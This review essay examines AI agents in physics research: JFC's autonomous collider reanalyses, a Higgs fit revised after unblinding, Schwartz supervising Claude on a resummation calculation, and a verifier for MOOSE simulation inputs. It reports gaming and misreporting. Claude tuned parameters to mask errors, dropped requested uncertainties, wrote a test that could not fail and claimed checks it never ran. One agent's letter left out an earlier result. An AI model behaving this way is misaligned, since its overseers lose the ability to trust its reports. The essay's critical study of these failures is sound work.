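*Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every physics tool a machine-readable description of its conventions, so that software can detect such mismatches. LaMET-Agent's labels do something similar within one package, but the field has no shared system yet.

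### How a correct program can give a misleading scan

A scan can mislead even when every program and convention is right. The simplest mistake is a range that excludes the best values. A best fit at the edge of the range is a warning sign, but a scan can also find a decent fit in the middle and miss a better one outside.

Many scans also need a prior for each parameter, and more than one prior could look neutral. If a particle's mass is between 100 and 10,000 GeV, a prior that is flat in the mass gives a 9% chance that the mass is below 1,000 GeV, while one that is flat in the logarithm of the mass gives 50%.

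Trotta, Feroz and colleagues compared these two kinds of prior in *The impact of priors and observables on parameter inferences* (2008), using a simple version of supersymmetry, a theory that predicts a partner for every known particle. They found that the data were too weak to determine the preferred parameter values independently of the prior, and that the apparent preference for low masses came almost entirely from the prior combined with one disputed measurement. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) advises users to check that priors proposed by a language model cover the hypothesis being tested.

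The method of combining data matters too. Some scans keep only the points within the 95% limits of every experiment. In *Simple and statistically sound recommendations for analysing physical theories*, AbdusSalam, Agocs and colleagues (2020) simulated five measurements of one quantity and found that all five limits included the true value only 78% of the time. When the measurements were combined properly, the resulting limits included it 95% of the time, as intended.

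Finally, a scan may stop before it has explored enough. AbdusSalam and colleagues tested several methods on a four-parameter problem with a narrow, curved region of good fits. Random sampling found only 7 good points in ten million, while an adaptive method found more than 11,500 in 200,000. A random scan of 100,000 points would have about a 93% chance of finding no good points, and a careless analyst might then conclude that the data had ruled out the theory.

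EasyScan includes adaptive methods, but an agent still has to configure them properly. Its "Number of points" setting means the number of trials in a random scan, the number of accepted points in a basic Markov chain, and the maximum number of iterations in a best-fit search, so a value that suits one method may be far too small for another. EasyScan's automatic summary gives the number of rows and the best point, but neither shows whether the scan has explored enough.

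The benchmark did not test this either. One task asked for only 20 accepted points in a theory with 17 parameters, which is enough to show that the programs work together but far too few to map the good region. A closure test, using artificial data made from known parameter values, would be more informative. Repeating the scan with a different prior and random seed would then show whether the answer depends on either.

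## Collider measurements by agents on archived data

In LaMET-Agent and EasyScan, people choose the method and fixed code does the arithmetic. Some collider physicists have given agents much more freedom. Their agents receive the data and a description of the goal, then choose a method and write the code. The data come from public archives of the ALEPH detector, which recorded electron–positron collisions at CERN's LEP collider, and the CMS detector, which records proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, LEP's successor in the same tunnel.

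Moreno and colleagues, mostly at MIT, built Just Furnish Context (JFC), a framework that requires human approval at only one point. Its June 2026 version presents six analyses by Claude Opus 4.8, each of which took roughly ten hours on a subscription costing about $200 a month. The Electron-Positron Alliance, which reanalyses LEP data, used agents for a similar measurement but had physicists check every stage.

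### How JFC reviews its own work

JFC consists mainly of written instructions for the coding agent Claude Code. One agent coordinates the project, and fresh agents with no memory of earlier steps do the work:

1. Strategy. The agent surveys earlier analyses, chooses a method and decides which data must stay hidden.
2. Exploration and processing. It inspects the samples, writes the event selection and runs closure tests.
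3. Expected result. It fits artificial data that match the prediction exactly, then adds a known signal and checks that the fit recovers it.
4. Partial look. It fits a random 10% of the hidden data and looks for obvious problems.
5. Human approval. The program stops and gives a person the draft, a checklist and the 10% results. The person can approve, request changes or halt the analysis.
6. Full result. The agent fits all the data and writes the final report.

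Other agents review each stage. A "physics reviewer" sees only the original prompt and the draft, so that it judges the work as an outside referee would. A "critical reviewer" checks the work against JFC's own standards line by line and asks what a competing group would have done. An arbiter then passes the work, sends it back or calls for a person. The arbiter cannot overrule automatic red flags, such as negative event counts, efficiencies above 100%, fits that don't converge, and a $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom above 5.

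The arrangement copies a large collaboration's internal review, but the reviewers all run on the same model as the agent they review, so they may make the same mistakes.

The blinding is also weaker than it sounds. JFC's instructions forbid agents to open the hidden data before approval, but Moreno and colleagues report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. Making the files inaccessible until a person releases them would be safer. For most of these measurements, the answer was already public, so the agents could have known it without opening the hidden data.

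### Nine numbers against published values

Five of the six analyses used ALEPH data and one used CMS data. Together they produced nine numbers that have a published counterpart.

| Quantity | Published | Agent | Agent's error relative to published error | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z mass (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | 13 times | −0.6 |
| Z width (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | 3 times | −3.4 |
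| Peak rate of Z decays to hadrons (nb) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | 12 times | +1.3 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | 21 times | −0.7 |
| Share of hadronic Z decays that give bottom quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | 16 times | −0.1 |
| Forward–backward asymmetry of bottom quarks | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | 5 times | −0.9 |
| Weak mixing angle ($\sin^2\theta$) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | 5 times | +0.8 |
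| Strong coupling | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | 22 times | −0.6 |
| Higgs-to-tau signal strength | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | 3 times | +0.2 |

Eight of the nine pulls lie between −2 and 2. But most of the agent's error bars are so wide that agreement was likely anyway. Only the Z width and the Higgs result have errors within about three times the published ones, and the agent's Z width disagrees with the published value.

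In its report, the agent attributes that disagreement to the event selection. The Z appears as a peak in the collision rate as the beam energy changes, and its width is measured mostly by comparing the rate beside the peak with the rate at the top. The selection lost a different share of events at different energies, and the agent did not fully correct for this. In the simplest formula for the peak, an uncorrected loss of about 2.6% of the events at 2 GeV from the centre would reduce the measured width by the observed amount.

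The agent's value for the strong coupling was 9.8% too low, but this offset was within its uncertainty of about 17%. The prompt had asked for a measurement precise enough to bear on a dispute over whether the coupling is 0.1180 or, as some analyses of LEP data find, near 0.1136. The agent's uncertainty is more than four times the gap between those values, so its result cannot distinguish between them.

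The agent's Z mass differs from ALEPH's by 25 MeV, about eight times the agent's statistical error of 3 MeV. Both analyses use ALEPH data and probably share many of the same events, so chance can hardly explain the difference. Something in the method shifted the mass, and the pull is only −0.6 because a systematic error of 40 MeV covers the shift. The agent's result for the share of decays to bottom quarks is better than its wide error suggests, since it differs from the published value by less than the statistical error. The neutrino count is far less precise than the original, but it is good enough to rule out two or four types.

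### A Higgs result that changed after unblinding

The signal strength, $\mu$, is the observed rate of Higgs bosons decaying to two tau particles divided by the rate the Standard Model predicts. A value of 1 matches the prediction, and 0 means no such decays. The agent looked for events in which one tau decays to a muon and the other to hadrons, and found 27,240 candidates, nearly all of them background.

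The prompt for this analysis contained a lot of expert advice. It cited the official CMS papers, specified one of the event categories, gave a method for estimating one of the main backgrounds, and set the uncertainty on another at 10–15%. It left open how to handle top-quark pairs, which can imitate the signal. The agent took their number from simulation and gave it an uncertainty of ±35%, which Moreno and colleagues call arbitrary. With human approval, it then fitted the full data and got $\mu=0.34\pm1.20$.

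The agent then changed the top-quark constraint. Top quarks almost always produce bottom quarks, so events with a jet from a bottom quark are rich in top pairs. The main selection rejects those events, so they can serve as a control region, where an analyst can measure a background without using the signal data. In the new fit, which included the control region, the number of top pairs was only 0.653 ± 0.078 times the simulation's prediction. Subtracting this smaller background left more events as possible signal, and $\mu$ rose to $1.20\pm1.13$.

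Comparing each fit with the published CMS value of $1.01\pm0.41$ gives

$$\frac{0.34-1.01}{\sqrt{1.20^2+0.41^2}}\approx-0.53
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\frac{1.20-1.01}{\sqrt{1.13^2+0.41^2}}\approx0.16$$

Both fits agree with CMS, so agreement with CMS could not show which fit was right. Given the second fit's uncertainty, any value from about −1.4 to 3.4 would have agreed. That range includes both no Higgs decays to taus and three times the predicted number. The two analyses probably share some data, but allowing for this changes the pulls only slightly, to about −0.6 and 0.2.

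Comparing the agent's two fits with each other is more informative. The second uses nearly all the information in the first and adds the control region, so Barlow's rule for overlapping analyses should roughly apply. The difference between them then has an error of $\sqrt{1.20^2-1.13^2}\approx0.4$. The actual shift of 0.86 is about twice that, which should happen by chance only a few per cent of the time. Someone should find out why the fit is so sensitive to one background, although the shift doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

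Moreno and colleagues report the first result openly and defend the change. The control region provides a direct measurement of the background, whereas the original uncertainty had no real basis. The agent had already made this measurement but had not used it in the fit, and it found and corrected the omission itself. The second fit is clearly better physics, and I expect most referees would insist on it.

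The problem is that the agent made the change after seeing a low result, and the revision stopped once it had "moved the result onto the Standard Model". Klein and Roodman describe this as stopping bias. If the first fit had given 1.0, the arbitrary ±35% might still be there. An equally arbitrary choice that pushed the result towards 1 would have attracted less attention.

The agent could have avoided the problem, because the control region contains no hidden data and was available from the start. JFC's automatic checks were unlikely to detect the omission. Top pairs make up 56–80% of the control regions, so a 35% shortfall would lower the ratio of data to simulation only to about 0.7 or 0.8, and JFC accepts anything from 0.5 to 2. The shortfall is also just one standard deviation of a ±35% uncertainty, while the red flag for such shifts requires three. The 10% look was also unlikely to reveal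 it, since a fit to a tenth of the data is even less precise.

JFC's procedure requires human approval before the full fit. After that, it requires a review by two agents but no second human approval, even if the method changes. According to the project's timing records, people did review and revise the analyses at this stage, so only the work before unblinding was done without human input.

An agent also condensed the analysis into a journal-style letter, which discloses less than the surrounding paper. The letter presents the control region as part of the design and never mentions 0.34. It also attributes the low precision to the single decay channel and the partial data set "rather than" the method. But Moreno and colleagues calculated that with as much data and as good a simulation as CMS had, and similar systematic errors, the expected error would fall only to 0.65. They attribute the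 remaining gap from CMS's 0.41 to the method and design.

The statistical error is also puzzling. The letter reports 0.23, but the same calculation with more data and no systematic errors gives 0.45, and more data should make a statistical error smaller. The two numbers may be defined differently, but a human reviewer should ask about the discrepancy.

The most rigorous check on the Higgs analysis was a rebuild of its statistical model in Combine, CMS's own fitting program. The two programs gave almost identical likelihoods across the whole range of $\mu$ and the same significance of 1.152 standard deviations. This test rules out most errors in the fitting software, but not errors in the model, so rebuilding the first fit would presumably have reproduced its value of 0.34 too.

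### A test that every fit passed

The agent in the Higgs analysis also made an error in the goodness-of-fit test it wrote, which gave every fit a p-value (the same quantity as LaMET-Agent's $Q$) of about 0.99. It later switched to a standard test, which compares the fit with a model that matches every bin exactly. The main fit then passed narrowly, with a p-value of 0.065.

The faulty results should have looked suspicious. If the models are correct, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so three independent fits would all give values above 0.98 less than once in 100,000 tries. JFC's red flags cover poor fits but not fits that are too good. Before approving the unblinding, a person sees a summary that includes the goodness of fit. Moreno and colleagues do not say whether the agent had replaced the test by then. If it had not, the person saw a number that looked reassuring but was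 meaningless.

The agent could have exposed the fault with a simple closure test, by removing the largest background from the model and rerunning the test. A working test would then return a p-value near zero, but the agent's would probably have stayed near 0.99.

### Three models with the same prompt

Moreno and colleagues repeated the Higgs analysis with two other models, using the same prompt and framework. The agent got a value near or somewhat above the Standard Model's with GPT-5.5, as it had with Claude Opus 4.8, and a slightly negative value with Claude Fable 5. A negative value would mean fewer events than the background alone should produce. All three results were compatible with the published value.

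The Opus and Fable results differ by more than 1.2, which exceeds the full error on the Opus result. Both analyses used the same collision data, so much of the random fluctuation should cancel in the difference. Most of the spread probably comes from the agents' choices, such as how they selected events and treated backgrounds. With only one run per model, nobody can tell how much of the spread is due to the model and how much would appear between two runs of the same model. Repeating the analysis ten times with one model would give an estimate of the variation between runs, which none of the error bars includes.

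### A measurement with no earlier result

One of the ALEPH analyses measured the Lund jet plane and had no published answer to match. When a Z decays to quarks, each quark radiates gluons and becomes a spray of particles called a jet. A jet can be reconstructed as a series of splittings, and the Lund jet plane plots each one by its angle and the sideways momentum of the weaker branch. The density of points shows how quarks radiate. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider had measured the plane in proton collisions, but Moreno and colleagues know of no earlier measurement in electron–positron collisions. They also believe the ALEPH result is the first new particle-physics measurement that an AI agent has produced autonomously, and they present it as a candidate for others to check.

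The agent used 1.29 million events and found an average of 4.751 ± 0.224 splittings in each half of an event. The statistical error is only 0.0014, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the method. The main step is unfolding, which uses a simulation of the detector to work back from what it recorded to what the particles really did. The agent repeated this step in several ways:

| Variation | Change in the average |
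|---|---|
| Different starting guesses, taken from modern simulations | Less than 0.02% |
| Correction rebuilt to match each modern simulation's particles | At most 0.67% |
| Simpler correction, one bin at a time | 0.10% |
| Different unfolding algorithm | 0.19% |
| Data from 1992, 1993 and 1995 instead of 1994 | At most 0.11% |

These are good checks on the unfolding algorithm, but they all depend on one simulation of the ALEPH detector. If the real detector missed 5% more slow particles than the simulated one, all the variations would give about the same number, and it would be too low. Normally an analyst would repeat the correction with a second full simulation, but the archive has only one. The agent estimated the resulting uncertainty indirectly, at about 3%, and stated the limitation plainly.

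For the closure test, the agent built the correction from one part of the simulation and applied it to another part, where it knew the true values. The $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom was 2.44. If the test covered the 57 bins in the final result, a correct procedure would do this badly less than once in a million tries. The agent's alarm threshold was 3, so the test counted as a marginal pass. The bias was only about 0.4%, and the agent added that amount to the uncertainty, which seems reasonable. But the threshold is much too lenient, since with 57 bins any value above about 1.4 deserves a look.

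The reviewer agents caught a serious overstatement in the first draft, which claimed that the data excluded modern simulations "at high significance". They traced the claim to an oversimplified treatment of errors that affect many bins together, and forced a revision. The final letter does not make the claim, but its conclusion still depends heavily on the theoretical error assumed for the simulations. The $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom is between 6.9 and 14.7 if the simulations have no theoretical error, and between 0.9 and 1.5 if they have an error of 6–20% per bin.

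The letter still calls the difference from the simulations "a genuine feature of the data", and that needs more checking. The measured density is 9–18% above four modern simulations, but its average is within about 1.3% of the old simulation that supplied the correction. ALEPH had tuned the old simulation to its own data, so the close agreement may be harmless. But physicists also tuned the modern simulations to LEP data, which makes such a large excess surprising. Most of the excess is a single overall factor, which a mismatch of conventions could produce.

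One possible mismatch involves particles that travel a few centimetres before decaying, mainly neutral kaons and Λ particles. Their decay products make up nearly a tenth of the charged particles from a Z. The letter's definition excludes these products. If the archived simulation counted them and the modern ones did not, the data would appear too high by roughly the observed amount. This is a guess, but the letter mentions no check of it. The total number of charged particles per event was already measured at LEP, so comparing it with those older results would be an easy way to start.

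### Thrust, with physicists checking each stage

Badea, Chen and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe the Electron-Positron Alliance's measurement of thrust, which shows how closely the particles in an event line up along one direction:

$$T=\frac{|p_{1,\parallel}|+|p_{2,\parallel}|+\dots}{p_1+p_2+\dots}$$

Here $p_1$, $p_2$ and so on are the magnitudes of the particles' momenta, and $\parallel$ marks the part of each momentum along the line that gives the largest thrust. Two narrow back-to-back jets give a thrust near 1, and particles spread evenly in all directions give 0.5. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex wrote the analysis code and the text, working from ALEPH's published paper and some older programs. The physicists wrote no code, but they had to approve the event selection, the unfolding settings, the method of combining errors, the final figures and the wording of the conclusions.

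Their checks turned up several problems:

- Plots of particle directions showed an excess in one region around the beam. The physicists traced it to part of the detector and corrected it before continuing.
- A code audit found serious defects, including wrong default inputs and poor handling of failed jobs.
- The work had been following older scripts that covered only part of a year's data, and the team redirected it to the full 1994 set.
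- Removing all neutral particles changed the result by about 23%. The physicists recognised that this measures a different quantity, so they kept the change out of the error bar. Including it would have raised errors of a few per cent to more than 20%.

An automatic test might have caught the failed jobs, but the decision about neutral particles required someone who understood what the measurement meant. Badea and colleagues say that this kind of judgement is the hardest to turn into software tests. They didn't keep the messages from the project, and reconstructed its history afterwards from its files. That history often doesn't show whether an error came from the agent or from older code, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate for the agents.

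The physicists also missed some mistakes. In the version based on a run of 5 March 2026, one section states that the analysis does not yet correct for photons radiated before the collision, but later sections describe and apply that correction. The number of data events is about 1.33 million in one place and 700,000 in another. The simulated particles' directions around the beam also show a ripple, which Badea and colleagues attribute to the program that generates the collisions. That is doubtful, because with unpolarised beams the program should produce no preferred direction around the beam. The cause remains unclear, but the ripple probably has little effect on thrust, which doesn't depend on how an event is oriented.

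The final curve agrees with ALEPH's 2004 result, with a $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom of 0.36 over 42 bins. This figure treats the bins as independent, although Badea and colleagues warn that any comparison must account for the strong correlations between them. It also doesn't show the direction of the differences. The new values are 1.5–5% higher than the published ones in all eight bins between 0.89 and 0.97, and lower in the three bins above 0.97. About 1.2% of all events have moved from the top three bins to the eight below. The statistical errors in those eight bins are well under 1%, so the shift is probably not chance.

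A shift of this size could matter because theorists would use the curve to determine the strong coupling, and the rate of events away from $T=1$ is roughly proportional to the coupling. The two disputed values of the coupling differ by less than 4%. Before anyone uses the new curve to determine the coupling, the team should find out which step moved the events, for example by applying ALEPH's own corrections one at a time.

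The Alliance has since begun exploratory work on data from DELPHI, another LEP detector, where agents help identify kaons and pions. Badea, Bossi and colleagues (2026), in *Using Agentic AI Without Losing the Physics*, note that agents have fewer earlier analyses to follow there. They keep each task small enough for a physicist to inspect, and the physicist validates each step before the work continues.

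## A Harvard theory calculation done by Claude

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 supervising Claude Opus 4.5 on a research calculation in particle theory. In a March 2026 account on Anthropic's website, he describes Claude's mistakes in unusual detail.

Schwartz picked the kind of problem a second-year graduate student might get, with established methods and a clear end point. He was confident he could solve it alone. When he asked the leading models for the whole paper in one prompt, they all failed. He then guided Claude step by step, using only text instructions. He never edited a file or pasted in his own calculations, though his rules let him paste in work by GPT and Gemini.

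The three models wrote a joint plan, which Claude split into 102 tasks. The paper went through more than 110 drafts. The final version, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), credits Claude with all the calculations, while Schwartz takes full responsibility for the content.

### The kink at C = 3/4

The C-parameter describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. It is 0 for two back-to-back jets and 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions. In the simplest calculation, the collision produces a quark, an antiquark and a gluon. Their momenta must cancel, so they lie in a plane and C cannot exceed 3/4, where the predicted rate drops suddenly to zero. The next order of the calculation adds a fourth particle and allows values above 3/4, but the predicted rate grows without limit as C approaches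 3/4 from above, roughly as $\ln^2 c$, where $c=\frac83(C-\frac34)$. Resummation adds up the largest terms from every order, which makes the prediction finite.

To do this, theorists use a factorisation formula, which splits the rate into parts that they can calculate separately:

$$\text{rate}\sim H\times\left(J_q\otimes J_{\bar q}\otimes J_g\otimes S\right)$$

The hard function $H$ describes the production of the three energetic particles. Each jet function $J$ describes the narrow spray that one of these particles turns into, and the soft function $S$ describes low-energy gluons. The symbol $\otimes$ means summing over all the ways the sprays and soft gluons can add up to the same $c$.

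### Results adjusted to look right

By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The plots matched expectations. Then Schwartz read the draft closely and found that Claude had been changing parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for errors. When he questioned a term containing $\ln 3$, Claude admitted that it had been "just masking the problem".

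The uncertainty band was also wrong. Schwartz had asked for a band that combined variations of three energy scales, one each for the hard, jet and soft functions. Claude decided the hard variations were too large, dropped them, and then smoothed the curve. The plot looked as an expert would hope, so nobody could have found the problem from the plot alone. At about this stage, Schwartz asked Claude to check again, and it could find no more mistakes. The final paper restores the hard variations and gives an uncertainty of about 15–20% near the edge.

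One shortcut in the code made a test meaningless. Claude had replaced the resummation formula with the fixed-order result multiplied by a suppression factor. The test was to switch the resummation off and check that the program returned the fixed-order result, as a correct program should. Claude's program would pass whether or not its resummation was right, because switching it off set the factor to 1. Finding the problem took hours of debugging.

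Claude also kept returning to textbook conventions, even after Schwartz made it write down the ones in use. Conventions are easy to confuse in this calculation. For example, an early draft defines the hard logarithm as $\ln(\mu^2/Q^2)$ and the final paper defines it as $\ln(Q^2/\mu^2)$, where $Q$ is the collision energy and $\mu$ is an arbitrary scale. Both definitions are valid, but anyone who copies a formula from one document to the other must reverse the sign of every term with an odd power of the logarithm.

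### A wrong formula behind a good plot

The most serious mistake was in the factorisation formula. Schwartz and two colleagues had previously treated similar edges in two other measures of event shape, thrust and heavy jet mass. Claude's notes on that work, in Anthropic's *Task 1.1*, list its formula among the ideas to extend to the C-parameter. In the draft of 22 December, *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation* (Schwartz, 2025), Claude reused the earlier jet functions and changed only the scale.

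Those jet functions depend only on a jet's mass $m$. For the C-parameter, the direction in which the jet spreads matters too. The draft and the final paper give these values for the amount that one jet adds to C:

$$\frac{8}{3}\,\frac{m^2}{Q^2}\quad\text{(draft)}\qquad\qquad \frac{9}{2}\,\sin^2\!\phi\;\frac{m^2}{Q^2}\quad\text{(final)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the angle between the plane in which the jet splits and the plane of the three original particles.

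A short calculation shows the error. The C-parameter is $3(\lambda_1\lambda_2+\lambda_2\lambda_3+\lambda_3\lambda_1)$, where the three $\lambda$ values describe how the momentum is spread along three perpendicular axes and sum to 1. If all the particles lie in one plane, $\lambda_3=0$ and $C=3\lambda_1\lambda_2$, which cannot exceed 3/4. A jet that splits within the plane therefore cannot raise C above 3/4, but the draft's formula allows it to. Claude noted in the draft that soft gluons in the plane cannot do this, but did not apply the same reasoning to the jets.

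Schwartz did not spot the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he then needed hours to confirm that it was wrong. To correct it, he told Claude in one short prompt that this part was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles, which Claude did successfully.

The wrong draft reported "excellent agreement" with EVENT2, a trusted program that simulates these collisions at fixed order. The comparison used the form

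$$B=c_0+c_1x+c_3\ln x+c_4\ln^2x,\qquad x=C-\tfrac34$$

Claude fitted $c_0$ and $c_1$ to the simulation, so only $c_3$ and $c_4$ were predictions. Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber had published results in 1997 that determine both of these coefficients, and Claude had summarised their paper in Anthropic's *Task 1.2*. The comparison with the simulation therefore confirmed a known result and did not test the new formula.

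Correcting the formula left this comparison almost unchanged. The new jet functions contain an extra $\ln 3$ term, but it cancels against one in the corrected soft function, so $c_3$ and $c_4$ stay the same. The fitted constant $c_0$ was 239 in the draft, and the final paper's fit corresponds to about 244. The mistake mattered for the higher-order terms, which EVENT2 does not calculate and which were the purpose of the project.

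### The checks that exposed the bugs

Claude did not know which checks to run, so Schwartz walked it through the standard ones. Each check revealed bugs in the equations or the code.

One was renormalisation-group invariance. The scale $\mu$ is a bookkeeping device that separates the hard, jet and soft parts, so the complete prediction must not depend on it. Suppose the three parts contribute

$$3\ln\frac{Q}{\mu}\;-\;5\ln\frac{Q\sqrt c}{\mu}\;+\;2\ln\frac{Qc}{\mu}$$

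The coefficients add up to zero, so $\mu$ cancels and the sum is $-\frac12\ln c$. If someone copies a jet coefficient of −4 from another calculation, the coefficients add up to 1, and doubling $\mu$ changes the sum by −0.69. The analyst then knows something is wrong, but not which part.

This check works only if someone has calculated all the parts separately. In the December draft, Claude first used the condition to calculate the missing soft coefficient, 94/3. An appendix then presented a "direct" calculation with the same answer and described the agreement as a nontrivial check. But the appendix's formula for the coefficient depends on the number of quark types. The integral it supposedly came from involves only the angles between one gluon and three jets, so it cannot produce that dependence. In the final paper, the corresponding coefficient is about 12.5 and does not depend on the number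 of quark types.

Elsewhere in the draft, Claude listed another set of coefficients and said they summed to zero, "as required by RG consistency", but they sum to 17/3.

Another standard check is the fixed-order limit. If a resummed formula is $e^{-0.1L^2}$, where $L$ is a large logarithm, its expansion begins $1-0.1L^2$, and a direct calculation at that order must give the same 0.1. In this calculation, the expansion had to reproduce the 1997 coefficients. The December draft appeared to pass, but its derivation of $c_3$ left out the soft coefficient of 94/3. Including it would have made the check fail by changing the logarithm's coefficient, before the overall normalisation, from about 19 to about 3.

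When Schwartz asked Claude to verify this kind of expansion, it repeatedly wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. When he challenged one document, Claude conceded that it was not a verification. More generally, Claude would say "verified" without having checked. It also tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz had to repeat the request until it found nothing new. Written instructions to be honest helped only a little.

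### Three models checking each other

Schwartz also had Claude write out its calculations in much more detail than the paper needed, and had GPT and Gemini check them. The models caught many of each other's errors. GPT also solved the hardest integral, and Claude then used the solution. Schwartz took agreement among all three as a good sign that a calculation was right, but in a few places all three missed the same terms.

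For example, none of the models could correctly apply the $\overline{\text{MS}}$ scheme, a standard convention for removing infinities along with certain constants. They left in a stray $\ln 4\pi$, about 2.5. The models had probably been trained on many of the same textbooks and papers, which place these constants differently, so their shared mistake is not surprising.

Shared mistakes make a vote much less reliable. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of errors. If the misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of errors. But if half of each model's misses are errors that every model would miss, all three miss about 10%. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly reduce that figure. The renormalisation-group check doesn't have this weakness, because the requirement that $\mu$ cancels comes from the theory, not from another model.

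### Mistakes left in the final paper

Some errors remain in the version dated 7 January 2026. The equation defining the new jet function sets a squared mass equal to a squared momentum divided by a momentum, so the units don't match. The derivation of the $\sin^2\phi$ factor first attributes the effect to splitting within the plane and then, correctly, to splitting out of the plane.

The paper's coefficients for the double logarithm, $\ln^2 c$, are also inconsistent. It gives the jet contribution as $+4\mathcal C$ and the soft contribution as $-4\mathcal C$, where $\mathcal C = 17/3$ is the total colour factor. These would cancel, but the paper gives their sum as $-8\mathcal C$. The final result, which agrees with Catani and Webber, requires a sum of $-4\mathcal C$. Checking renormalisation-group invariance for the double logarithm would have caught the error, since invariance requires a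 soft contribution of $-8\mathcal C$, but the paper's explicit check covers only the single logarithms.

The final plot may still be right. With the resummation almost switched off, the program's output closely followed the fixed-order formula, which it would not have done if the code had used the soft term as printed. The code is probably right and some of the published equations are wrong, the opposite of what happened in the dispute over supercooled water. A physicist who tried to rebuild the calculation from those equations could therefore easily get a different answer.

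### Two weeks instead of a year

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken one to two years with a graduate student, or three to five months working alone. By the second estimate, Claude made the work about six to eleven times faster, even counting the time Schwartz spent checking. These are one expert's guesses about a single project, in an account published by the model's developer, but the saving was probably large even if they are too generous.

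Much of the time saved came from Claude acting quickly on an expert's instructions. A student who didn't know a standard check might need two weeks to learn and carry it out, while Claude needed about five minutes once Schwartz had named it. Claude also made hundreds of plots to help find bugs.

However, the same experiment is strong evidence against using such a result unchecked. Without Schwartz, the project would have produced a professional-looking paper with a wrong central formula, an apparent match to simulation and several false claims of verification. Schwartz also found the errors more easily because he had chosen a problem he could solve himself. A physicist using Claude outside their own field would have been much less likely to notice that the C-parameter needs its own jet function.

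### Later models in 2026

Claude Opus 4.5 is now about a year old, and newer models are much more capable. By March 2026, Schwartz was using language models for all his research and usually ran four or five projects at once. He said the tools were steadily improving, though most of his attempts at ambitious problems still failed. He gave no error counts for the newer models, so readers can't tell from his account how much less often they make these mistakes.

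In *A Scientific Human-Agent Reproduction Pipeline*, Birk, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, to reproduce a published method for identifying particle jets. People reviewed the work at set points. Three runs matched most of the published numbers, and repeated requests to cross-check usually caught small departures from the original method. During development, however, the agent once loaded a data column that contained the correct answers. The automated tests missed it, and finding such a leak required someone who knew the data set.

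Models have also made progress in calculating scattering amplitudes, the formulas that give the probabilities of particle collisions. In February 2026, physicists working with OpenAI had messy formulas for particular numbers of gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them and guessed a general formula, which an internal OpenAI model proved in about 12 hours. Anthropic (2026) pointed out that people had identified the problem before the model simplified and generalised their results. The blogger 4gravitons, a former amplitudes researcher who wrote *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You*, compared the internal model's contribution to several months' work by an unusually bright student, but complained that the paper reporting the result did not make clear how much people had helped.

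Later in 2026, Anthropic used its publicly available Claude Science system to solve an unsolved amplitudes problem that the blogger had posed as a challenge. The calculation cost about $1,000, and the blogger doubted that it would have been possible six months earlier. Anthropic paid the blogger to write about the result but did not control the conclusions, and the blogger had not seen the model's logs. The calculation followed a clear recipe from earlier papers, and its answer was particularly easy to verify. Another group got most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI.

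## Simulations that run but solve the wrong equations

Schwartz needed hours to confirm that Claude's formula was wrong. For some engineering simulations, a program can do part of the checking, because the input file lists the equation's terms one by one. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a program for MOOSE, an open-source package that simulates heat flow, fluid flow, deformation and other processes. MOOSE uses the finite-element method, which divides an object into small pieces and approximates the solution on each.

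### Reading the equation from the input file

A MOOSE input file describes the mesh, the materials, the boundary conditions and a set of "kernels", each of which adds one known term to the equation. MOOSE multiplies the equation by a test function $\psi$, integrates over the object, and looks for the field $u$ that makes the total zero for every $\psi$:

$$\sum_k r_k(u;\psi)+\sum_b r_b(u;\psi)=0$$

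Each $r_k$ comes from a kernel, and each $r_b$ comes from a boundary condition that sets a flow through the surface. Other boundary conditions fix the value of $u$ directly.

One request in the study describes a substance with a diffusivity of 0.1 m²/s spreading through a square one metre wide. The concentration starts at zero and stays zero on the left edge, while 1 mol/m² enters through the right edge every second. The equation is

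$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}-0.1\,\nabla^2u=0$$

The file therefore needs one kernel for the time derivative and another for diffusion with a coefficient of 0.1. MOOSE also has a kernel called `Diffusion`, whose coefficient is always 1. If a language model picks that one, the simulation runs normally, but after two seconds the concentration at the right edge is about 1.0 mol/m³ instead of 5.0. Both answers rise smoothly from left to right, so the wrong one looks plausible.

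The verifier can find this mistake without running the simulation. It looks up each kernel in a table, records "diffusion, coefficient 1", and compares this with the intended "diffusion, coefficient 0.1". In one real GPT-5.4 input, it found a diffusion coefficient of 1 instead of the expected 30. It also detects omissions. For example, if the file leaves out the inflow on the right edge, MOOSE treats that edge as insulated, and the verifier reports a missing boundary condition.

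The verifier recognises different ways of writing the same equation. For example, it adds two diffusion kernels with coefficients of 0.04 and 0.06 to get 0.1. When it can't work out a value, it marks the check as unresolved. Song and colleagues tested it on 962 harmless rewrites of expert files, and its verdict never changed. They also made 1,313 changes that altered the physics, of which the verifier flagged 1,286 and accepted none.

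### What the 68% counts

The benchmark has 220 requests, each with an expert's input file for comparison. The table shows five of the models that Song and colleagues tested. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra first wrote a structured summary of each request, while the other three worked from the request alone.

| Model | Inputs that ran, out of 220 | Ran, with a confirmed mismatch | Ran and passed every check |
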